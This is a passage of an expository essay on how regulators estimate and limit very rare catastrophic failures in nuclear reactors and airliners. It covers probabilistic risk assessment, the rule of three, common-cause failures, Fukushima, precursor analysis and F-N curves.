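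Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had grown, which raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put this in context, the AEC paid a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident. One calculation, based on limited operating experience, could show only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another combined equipment data with judgement and put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion. Wellock reports that the AEC's staff found these estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

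In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a different way to judge a design. He disliked the arbitrary distinction between credible accidents, which a design had to withstand, and incredible ones, which designers could ignore. He wanted engineers to study the whole range of accidents and plot each on a graph by its probability and the amount of radioactive iodine-131 it would release. A line across the graph marked the highest acceptable probability for each size of release, and this limit fell as the release grew.

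Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones with the same total harm, so he bent the line to require large releases to be even rarer. This made the line steeper than Jens Rasmussen's 45-degree line.

Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warned that people sometimes confuse a line like Farmer's with a curve showing how likely accidents of different sizes actually are. Farmer's line limits each accident separately, so a plant with fifty possible accidents just below the line could be fifty times as dangerous as a plant with one, and both would pass.

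Farmer's method also needed probabilities that engineers could defend, but their estimates for shutdown systems differed enormously. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that a reactor's rapid shutdown system failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Each plant had an upset that required a shutdown about once a year, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have about one failed shutdown a year. General Electric put the odds of failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components, and one had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. A figure as small as General Electric's is hard to believe unless the backups fail independently.

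### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A modern probabilistic risk assessment combines two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards, branching at each step according to whether a defence works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from one of those failures to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme.

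When a failure requires two independent faults, analysts multiply the probabilities of the faults. When either fault is enough, they add the probabilities, which is approximately correct if both are small. Suppose a pump stops if its motor fails (1 in 1,000) or its power supply fails (1 in 500). The chance that it stops is about 3 in 1,000. If two such pumps are fully independent, the chance that both stop is about 9 in a million. If they share one power supply, the chance is at least 1 in 500, because losing that supply stops both.

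The event tree below uses invented numbers. A plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. The backup generators fail in 1 in 1,000 of those outages. Batteries and steam-driven pumps then cool the fuel for some hours, and there is a 0.1 chance that nobody restores power before the core is badly damaged. After such damage, the containment fails with probability 0.1.

| Generators | Power restored in time | Containment | Result | Frequency per year |
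|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | – | – | Safe shutdown | 0.02997 |
| Fail | Yes | – | No core damage | 27 in a million |
| Fail | No | Holds | Core damage, no large release | 2.7 in a million |
| Fail | No | Fails | Core damage and a large release | 0.3 in a million |

The two bottom rows together give the core damage frequency for this sequence:

0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000003, or 3 in a million per year

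Multiplying by the chance that containment fails gives the frequency of a large release:

0.000003 × 0.1 = 0.0000003, or 3 in 10 million per year

The tree also shows which risks an improvement would reduce. Better generators make both core damage and a large release rarer. A stronger containment makes a large release rarer but doesn't change the core damage frequency.

Each probability has to take account of what has already happened, because a common cause can produce several failures. An analyst who multiplies the normal failure rates would miss this. Suppose that one loss of outside power in 100 comes from a flood that also disables the generators. The generators' chance of failing rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the core damage frequency rises elevenfold, to 33 in a million. In 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami that followed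 flooded most of its generators.

The numbers also differ in quality. Records of the electricity grid show how often plants lose outside power, and operators can test their generators regularly. Nobody has a comparable record of containment buildings exposed to molten cores, so the probability that one would fail has to be estimated from experiments, calculations and judgement. The final answer looks equally precise whichever kind of number went into it.

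A full assessment adds up the frequencies of many sequences like this one to get the plant's core damage frequency. Analysts may then estimate how much radioactive material would escape in each case, and finally how many people would be harmed, given the weather, population and evacuation. Each stage adds to the uncertainty from the one before.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first assessment on this scale was the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead it. The work took three years, some 60 people and about $4 million. In Wellock's view, the team's main technical advance was combining event trees and fault trees in one method.

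AEC leaders expected the study to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, and Rasmussen had given them roughly that figure before doing much of the analysis. The 1974 draft put the probability of a severe accident at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times higher. It also found that most such accidents would do less harm than people feared.

The list of likely causes was probably more useful than the total. Designers had concentrated on a sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, which seemed the hardest test. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk. The team also drew attention to the loss of all alternating-current power, shown in the event tree above, though the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The later accident at Three Mile Island was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error.

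So the analysis had identified an important kind of accident before it happened. That is good evidence that analysis can find dangerous failures in advance, but much weaker evidence that anyone can calculate how often they will happen.

The study's executive summary caused most of the controversy. It compared 100 reactors with fires, dam failures and other disasters, and claimed that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. As a footnote explained, the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, so it left out later cancers. The reactor estimates came from a model, and the team had studied only two reactors in detail, whereas records of actual events supported many of the other estimates.

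In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised probabilistic risk assessment as a method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also criticised the study's treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error, and its optimistic assumptions about evacuation. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. The accident revived interest in the method. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used probabilistic risk assessment to do so.

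Results still depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of how the NRC uses these studies, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same Westinghouse design and operator. The original calculations put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times higher than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. Such assessments are therefore more reliable for deciding which part of a plant to improve than for estimating how often it will melt down.

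### How safe is safe enough?

A core damage frequency is of little use to a regulator without some idea of what is acceptable. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety aims more clearly, and in 1986 the NRC adopted formal safety goals. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

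The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* records how the agency turned this into numbers. For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. In guidance for newer reactor types, the industry converts these into yearly limits:

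0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million (prompt death)

0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million (fatal cancer)

Both numbers are limits on the risk to an individual. They are the same whether a thousand people live near the plant or a million, so they don't directly limit how many people one accident could kill. They also don't cover land contamination, although NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much it can matter to a society. The NRC considered adding a goal for land contamination more than once and decided against it, partly because the methods for predicting contamination were weak.

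Calculating deaths around every plant is laborious, so regulators wanted simpler limits on the reactor itself. In 1983 the NRC tried a limit of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. It dropped this from its 1986 policy, then called it a "very useful" benchmark in 1990. The NRC had more trouble setting a limit on releases of radioactive material. In 1986 it suggested one large release per million reactor-years but didn't define "large". Its staff worked on a definition for years, and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent.

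They settled in 1997 on "large early release", which means a major escape of radioactivity before people nearby have effectively evacuated, with a potential for prompt harm to health. The working limits became:

- core damage: 1 in 10,000 reactor-years
- large early release: 1 in 100,000 reactor-years

If a plant is exactly at the limit for core damage, no more than one core-damage accident in ten can lead to a large early release if the plant is also to meet the limit for those releases. A fleet of 400 reactors at the release limit would have one large early release every 250 years on average.

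The illustrative sequence above, at 3 in a million, accounts for 3 per cent of the core-damage limit. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10 per cent of any such objective. The sequence is below that threshold, but the version with the flood is above it, at 33 per cent.

A company must meet the NRC's detailed regulations to get a licence, but it does not have to meet either limit. The NRC considered the uncertainties too large to require that, and uses the limits to judge its own rules and owners' proposed changes. The NRC would normally expect the owner of a plant above the limits to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it the same. In aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer must show that each catastrophic failure is about as rare as the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure before it can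 sell the aircraft.

### Detailed rules and safety cases

The main American regulations are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. They cover subjects ranging from staff training and quality assurance to aircraft impacts and accidents beyond the design basis. A company can read them and know much of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will want. The Code's newer *Design and Analysis Requirements* set overall safety criteria that design features and human actions must meet together. The NRC is now rewriting many of its other rules.

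Britain requires the operator to do more of the work. An operator needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and one of the licence's 36 standard conditions requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An operator might claim that the fuel will stay cool after a loss of outside power, explain which equipment ensures this, and support the explanation with calculations, test results and maintenance records. The regulator's specialists then look for weak points. The operator must keep the case up to date as the plant ages or changes.

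British operators also use design-basis accidents and probabilistic risk assessment, so the calculations can look much the same, but the legal duty differs. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, an employer must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Critchley (1984), in *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events*, explains that a measure is practicable if current knowledge makes it possible, while "reasonably" leaves room for judgement about what is feasible in the circumstances. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapse in an unsupported roadway, the Court of Appeal weighted that judgement towards safety by holding that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

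Meeting a numerical target therefore doesn't end a British operator's duty. If a cheap valve would make an already safe plant safer, the operator has to fit it or explain why not. In the United States, once a plant provides adequate protection, the NRC can require further improvements only if it shows that they would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. An improvement that costs slightly more than it is worth would probably fail the American test, but a British operator might still have to make it.

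The safety case grew out of British nuclear licensing. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland, and Parliament introduced licensing for commercial reactors two years later. The early power stations differed so much that one detailed rulebook would have been hard to write, so inspectors instead examined each operator's argument that its plant was safe. Britain extended the approach to major chemical sites in 1984, and to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

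Writing a safety case makes the operator think about its own hazards, which a company that only follows a list may never do. But the company wants the case to show that its operation is safe, and a long document full of calculations can hide that nobody looked hard for reasons to doubt this. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. An official inquiry found that the safety case had failed to identify the danger that caused the fire, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must already be safe.

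## What can be known about very rare failures

The Nimrod's long service misled the people who prepared its safety case, but a record without a disaster is still evidence of safety, and the strength of that evidence is easy to calculate. It is usually much weaker than it seems when the failures are as rare as those that concern aviation and nuclear regulators.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails at an unknown but constant rate of λ per hour, and has run for *T* hours without failing. The probability of a clean record that long is e^(−λ*T*). If λ is high, the clean record was a lucky accident. Statisticians often set the limit at 5 per cent, so they look for the failure rate that would produce such a record only one time in twenty:

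e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05

λ*T* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/*T*

If the failure rate were higher than 3/*T*, the chance of running for *T* hours without a failure would be less than about 5 per cent, so 3/*T* is the upper limit on the rate, with 95 per cent confidence. This "rule of three" also works for separate trials, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can claim only that the risk is below about 1 in 100, with the same confidence.

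The table applies the rule to aircraft and reactors. The aircraft figures use 81 million flight-hours a year, based on IATA's figure of 40.6 million flights in 2024 and an assumed average of two hours per flight.

| Claim | Failure-free experience needed | Time needed at today's scale |
|---|---|---|
| All system failures together cause less than one crash per 10 million flight-hours | 30 million flight-hours | Between four and five months for the world's airliners |
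| One kind of catastrophic failure happens less than once per billion flight-hours | 3 billion flight-hours | 37 years for the world's airliners |
| Core damage happens less than once per 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | 68 years for 440 reactors |
| Core damage happens less than once per 100,000 reactor-years | 300,000 reactor-years | Nearly 700 years for 440 reactors |

Even aviation can't directly confirm the billion-hour figure for one kind of failure within the life of a design, because no single aircraft model flies more than a fraction of those hours. But the world's airliners fly enough in a few months to check the total failure rate across all systems, which is what passengers care about.

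Reactors haven't run long enough for their operating record alone to show that they meet the NRC's limit of one core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Even if none of them had ever melted, the rule of three would only put the rate of core damage below one in 6,700 reactor-years.

A lower standard of proof doesn't help much. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing. This observer should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, the observer must either watch it do so for a billion hours or have had very good reasons to trust it beforehand.

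The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, so a record from calm weather is no guide to storms. It also overstates the risk when an analyst applies it to each of 50 parts and then combines the results, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter for software

A pump fails when a part wears out or breaks, and engineers know a lot about how parts break. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly. The mistake has been in the software from the start.

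In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out what it would take to measure the reliability of such software. If a system is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

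Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to fewer than 1 in 1,000 as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in their own work, because testing tends to find the common bugs first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

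The other hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority answer. If each version gets one input in a million wrong, and the mistakes are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team gets wrong will probably be one that another team gets wrong too.

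Tests can reveal severe dependence between versions, but they can't rule out weaker dependence that still matters. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that fail together once in ten million hours. An engineer who tested them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If the engineer then concluded that the versions were independent, the estimate of the system's failure rate could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

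Faster computers have changed this a little. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic message but accepted that engineers can now run far more simulated tests. This is most useful for a system that rarely has to act, such as the one that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The requirement for that system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, was one failure in ten million demands, which by the rule of three means 30 million simulated emergencies without a failure. For a newer British design, the UK EPR, it was one in a billion, which means three billion simulated emergencies. With that many tests, the main doubt is whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

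### How airliners became reliable

Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, so it is puzzling that airliners are as safe as they are. Downer, who has spent much of his career on this question, argues that the FAA's calculations were never really what made them safe.

Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls the difficulty a "march of nines". To build something that works 99.99 per cent of the time, engineers must understand whatever might happen to it once in 10,000 hours. For 99.999 per cent, they must understand what might happen once in 100,000 hours. Each additional nine brings in rarer combinations of weather, wear and human behaviour, which are less likely to appear in tests.

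In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when an 18-foot section of its roof tore off, and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. Boeing had planned for a torn fuselage by dividing the skin into ten-inch panels with metal straps, so that a crack would turn at the nearest strap, open a small flap and let the air out gently. But corrosion and fatigue had weakened the metal around many rivets at once, and the straps did not stop the tear. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning one that happens because a belief engineers had good reasons to hold turns out to be false. He thinks some accidents of this kind are unavoidable, but that engineers can learn a lot from them.

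In Downer's account, three things together made airliners reliable. Airlines flew them for an enormous number of hours, which revealed rare problems. Investigators studied the failures closely. Manufacturers changed their designs slowly, so the lessons still applied to the next model. They waited to use electronic flight controls and composite materials until air forces had flown with both for decades. On this view, when the FAA approves a new airliner, it is mostly judging that the aircraft is similar enough to older ones whose record it already knows.

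Concorde is Downer's main evidence. It had new wings, new alloys and a cruising speed more than twice that of other airliners, and only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000, when a burst tyre threw debris into a fuel tank. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

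One crash is weak evidence that Concorde was unsafe. An aircraft that crashes on average once in a million flights would still have a 5 per cent chance of crashing within its first 50,000. But the same arithmetic does more to weaken the case that Concorde was safe. It had never crashed before 2000, and by the rule of three that record showed only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it crashed less than about once in 17,000 flights.

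### New designs as a test

The evidence from more recent aircraft is mixed. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with fully digital flight controls. *Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry, a senior official at the British authority that certified it, admitted that its software could not be completely verified. Three A320s had fatal crashes in under four years. Investigators mostly blamed how pilots flew them rather than software errors, though cockpit design played a part. In the 1992 crash near Strasbourg, the crew had probably confused two descent modes that looked almost alike on the display. Airbus changed the display, and the A320 went on to have an excellent record. Downer would expect this pattern of early trouble followed by improvement through correction.

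The Boeing 787 is harder for him to explain. About half of its structure by weight is composite, more than in any earlier large airliner. It entered service in 2011 and flew more than 30 million hours before its first fatal accident, the Ahmedabad crash. By the rule of three, its fatal crash rate until then was below about one per ten million hours, which is close to the average for all airliners. So a big change in materials did no visible harm, perhaps because of earlier military experience with composites.

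Boeing had estimated that one of the 787's new lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight-hours. In January 2013 two of them failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown less than 100,000 hours in total. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures by then would have been about 1 in 20,000. The analysis was badly wrong, but the system for learning from failures worked as it should. Nobody died, the FAA grounded the aircraft, and flights resumed within months, once Boeing had redesigned the battery installation.

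The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airframe from the 1960s, and MCAS, a small addition, brought down two of the planes. Decades of experience with the 737 provided no evidence about MCAS. Regulators can learn a lot from a stable design's record about whatever hasn't changed, but somebody still has to judge whether the changes matter, and companies save a great deal of money when the changes are judged not to matter.

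This is also the weak point in Downer's theory. If a new aircraft does well, he can say that it was similar enough to older ones, and if it does badly, that it wasn't. Without a convincing measure of similarity, he can use it to explain an aircraft's record better than to predict it. Littlewood and Strigini had noticed the same problem in software, where nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

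His argument is stronger for reactors, though part of it depends on human choices. Reactors differ mostly because countries and companies chose to build different ones. France built 58 pressurised-water reactors in a few standard series, so a fault in one often leads to a repair in dozens. That makes learning easier, but it doesn't make up for the lack of accident data. The French fleet has run for roughly 2,000 reactor-years without a core melting, which shows only that core damage there is rarer than about one in 700 reactor-years. The premise that there will be too few accidents to learn from therefore holds up well for measuring safety but less well for improving it, because engineers can learn from a fault without knowing how often it occurs.

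### Predicted and observed meltdowns

There have still been enough reactor accidents for a rough check on the predictions, although the result depends heavily on what one counts. Five commercial reactors at three sites have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

| What counts | Number | Rate over about 20,000 reactor-years |
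|---|---|---|
| Every reactor with severe core damage | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| One accident per site | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One per site, plus three smaller partial melts | 6 | 1 in 3,300 |

The smaller accidents in the last row happened at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

Calculated frequencies for existing plants mostly fall between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more separate accidents by now would be about 1 in 900 if the true average were one in 100,000, and about one in three if it were one in 10,000. The record is therefore strong evidence that the world's reactors have not, on average, been as safe as the lowest calculated frequencies for individual plants would imply. It is compatible with the NRC's limit and with any average from one in 2,300 to one in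 32,000, because three accidents are too few to estimate the rate more precisely.

Defenders of the calculations have reasonable objections to this comparison. Most of the detailed assessments were for American plants, and the United States has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. That record is consistent with almost any rate between one in 900 and one in 200,000. Chernobyl's Soviet-designed reactor had an unstable core and no full containment building, and Western regulators would not have licensed it. Owners have also improved their plants after each accident, so the record from the early decades probably overstates today's risk.

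These reasons for discounting past accidents are valid, but they are easy to take too far. Downer points out that nuclear experts responded to both Chernobyl and Fukushima by explaining why other plants were different. Every accident has particular causes, and somebody usually fixes them afterwards. An industry that could exclude every accident for that reason would always have a perfect record. It is probably fairest to count the three sites, treat Fukushima as one event with three meltdowns, and accept a wide range of uncertainty.

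Counting Fukushima once makes sense because the three reactors did not fail independently. But this dependence also casts doubt on the calculations, which get their very small numbers by multiplying the probabilities of failures as though the failures were independent.

### When the backups fail together

A reactor might have two pumps, either of which can cool it. If each pump fails to start 1 in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together 1 in every million times.

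Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a bad batch of oil. Then

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. The pair has become 100 times less reliable, although each pump is exactly as good as before. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third pump that uses the same oil would hardly help. It would be better to buy oil from two suppliers.

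The answer depends on the shared fraction. If it were a hundredth instead of a tenth, the pair would fail about once in 90,000. Nobody can measure this fraction by testing one pump, and joint failures are so rare that few are on record. Analysts therefore have to pool data from many plants that may not be alike, and an error in the fraction can affect the result more than careful work on the individual parts.

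*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which engineers had ruled out redundant systems failing together. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had glided down out of the cloud. Airlines had thought this so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too large for it to handle. Its backup ran the same program and had already shut down for the same reason.

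### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Reactors 1, 2 and 3, which were running, shut down automatically. The emergency generators started, and for about 50 minutes the plant worked much as designed.

Then a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant. The four oldest reactors stood 10 metres above the sea, and the operator, TEPCO, had planned for a wave of about 6 metres. Water flooded the basements, which held most of the generators as well as switchgear and batteries. Two air-cooled generators stood high enough to stay dry, but they were useless because the switchgear that connected them to the plant was under water. A third, at reactor 6, kept running and supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6.

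Reactor 1 lost its cooling almost at once, and its fuel began to melt within hours. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam ran for about a day and a half at reactor 3 and about three days at reactor 2 before those cores melted too. The fuel's overheated cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of reactors 1 and 3. Some of the hydrogen passed through shared ventilation pipes into the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core, and exploded there.

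The accident is a clear example of common-cause failure. The air-cooled generators were meant to keep one problem from disabling every generator. They survived, but became useless when a component they shared with the other generators failed. Explosions and radiation at one reactor then slowed work at the next.

The 2011 Fukushima accident was partly foreseeable. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated, from a government assessment of earthquake risk, that a wave of up to 15.7 metres might reach the site. Managers asked for more study instead of building defences. Analysis had found the danger, so the premise that analysis can find the important failures holds in a narrow sense, but it could not supply a convincing probability. The last comparable tsunami on that coast was in 869, and with so few on record it was easy to regard the calculation as speculative. A rule that required defences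 against any credible wave might have worked better than one that first required agreement on how often such a wave would come.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford have turned this kind of doubt into a formula. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, they argue that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

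P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

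A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the report is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they scrutinised all of them as closely as the leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they know a patient's life may depend on it. Even if every calculation is correct, the theory can be wrong or the model may leave out something important.

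The formula can be applied to a reactor with invented numbers. An assessment puts core damage at one in 100,000 per year. There is a 10 per cent chance that the analysts missed something important, in which case the true figure is one in 1,000:

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000

If the owner adds equipment that lowers the calculated risk to 1 in 1,000,000, the total risk falls only to about 1 in 10,000. The money would be better spent on looking for what the analysts missed, or on a containment building that works whatever the cause of the accident.

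When a report estimates the probability of failure at one in a billion, a mistake in the report will usually mean that the plant is less safe than claimed, because the true probability has almost no room to be lower. With a moderate estimate, a mistake could just as well mean that the plant is safer. Any argument might contain a flaw, which raises the worry that no argument could ever be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are wrong. This helps only as far as the two are independent. Two teams with the same training and data may make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

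The probability of failure if the analysis is flawed is harder to estimate. Nobody knows it, and changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 makes the overall probability of failure almost ten times higher. So the formula gives good reason to distrust a very small probability, but we can't use it to find the right one.

### What analysis and near misses can still do

Engineers who use probabilistic risk assessment mostly accept these criticisms of the totals, but reply that its main use is to rank a plant's weaknesses. If the assessment shows that losing all electrical power contributes 30 times as much risk as a broken main pipe, either estimate could be off by a factor of two or three without changing what to fix first.

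This is a good reply for the failures that are on the list. But a ranking doesn't cover failures that nobody listed, and people are poor at noticing such gaps. In an experiment reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), people used a diagram of possible faults to judge how likely each was to stop a car from starting. When the diagram omitted whole categories of fault, people should have moved those probabilities to the branch marked "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. An analyst who sees a detailed diagram of a reactor may also fail to notice what it leaves out.

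Real events can fill some of the gaps. Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme for this on the advice of the Lewis group, which had criticised the Reactor Safety Study the year before. Its analysts take a real event at a plant where something went wrong and calculate how likely it was to lead to core damage, given the remaining defences. In the earlier example of an event tree, the chance of core damage is 1 in 10,000 after a loss of outside power, and 1 in 10 if the generators fail as well. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the chance was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

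Precursors are much more common than meltdowns, so regulators can count them. If 100 reactors have ten events in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, the estimated rate of core damage is about one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The chances come from the same models as the theory, so the estimate isn't independent of it, but it starts from failures that really happened, including combinations nobody had thought to put in the model. In 2002, for instance, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from the cooling water had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

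An incident at the same plant in 1977 was a much clearer warning. A relief valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built the reactor urged his managers to warn other owners, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and the core partly melted. This accident could have been foreseen, so reactor accidents are not always too rare and too varied to learn from. The United Airlines crew who narrowly missed a Virginia mountain in 1974 had given a very similar kind of warning.

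Fukushima had a precursor as well. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the sea defences of the Blayais plant in south-west France and flooded rooms at two reactors, disabling some of their safety pumps. The reactors stayed cool. The French operator raised the defences at Blayais and reviewed the flood risk at its other plants. The lesson concerned flooded basements rather than reactor design, so it applied to almost any plant by the sea. But no regulator had authority over both France and Japan, and nobody could order TEPCO to act on it.

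## How to weigh one very large accident against many small ones

People who argue for analysing accidents in advance start from the premise that one accident could kill very many people. They also tend to assume that deaths in one huge accident are worse than the same number spread over many small ones, but risk researchers disagree about that.

### Two technologies with the same average

Suppose technology A kills 100 people once a year, and technology B kills a million people once in 10,000 years. Both kill 100 people a year on average. Over a century, A kills about 10,000 people, while B has a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody.

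An F-N curve shows the difference. It plots the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*, usually on logarithmic axes, so an accident that kills 1,000 people also counts at *N* = 10. A's curve is flat at once a year and stops at 100 deaths, while B's is flat at once in 10,000 years and stops at a million.

A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and object to any technology whose curve rises above it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter on risks to life, gives the general form:

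*F* ≤ *C* / *N*^α

Here *C* sets the height of the line and α its steepness, so a line with α = 2 has a slope of −2. If the regulator chooses *C* so that A is exactly at the limit, the most it will allow for accidents that kill a million people is:

- slope −1: (1 × 100) ÷ 1,000,000 = once in 10,000 years
- slope −2: (1 × 100²) ÷ 1,000,000² = once in 100 million years

B is exactly at the first limit and exceeds the second by a factor of 10,000. The textbook calls the first limit risk neutral and the second risk averse. The first has the same slope as Rasmussen's line.

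The same chapter describes another risk-averse rule, which a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed. It takes the expected number of deaths a year and adds three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from year to year. If the accidents happen at random, the standard deviation is 100 for A and 10,000 for B, so A scores 400 and B scores 30,100, which makes B about 75 times worse. Someone who merely feels that large accidents deserve extra weight has no obvious reason to prefer a factor of 75 to a factor of 10,000.

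### Limits that regulators have used

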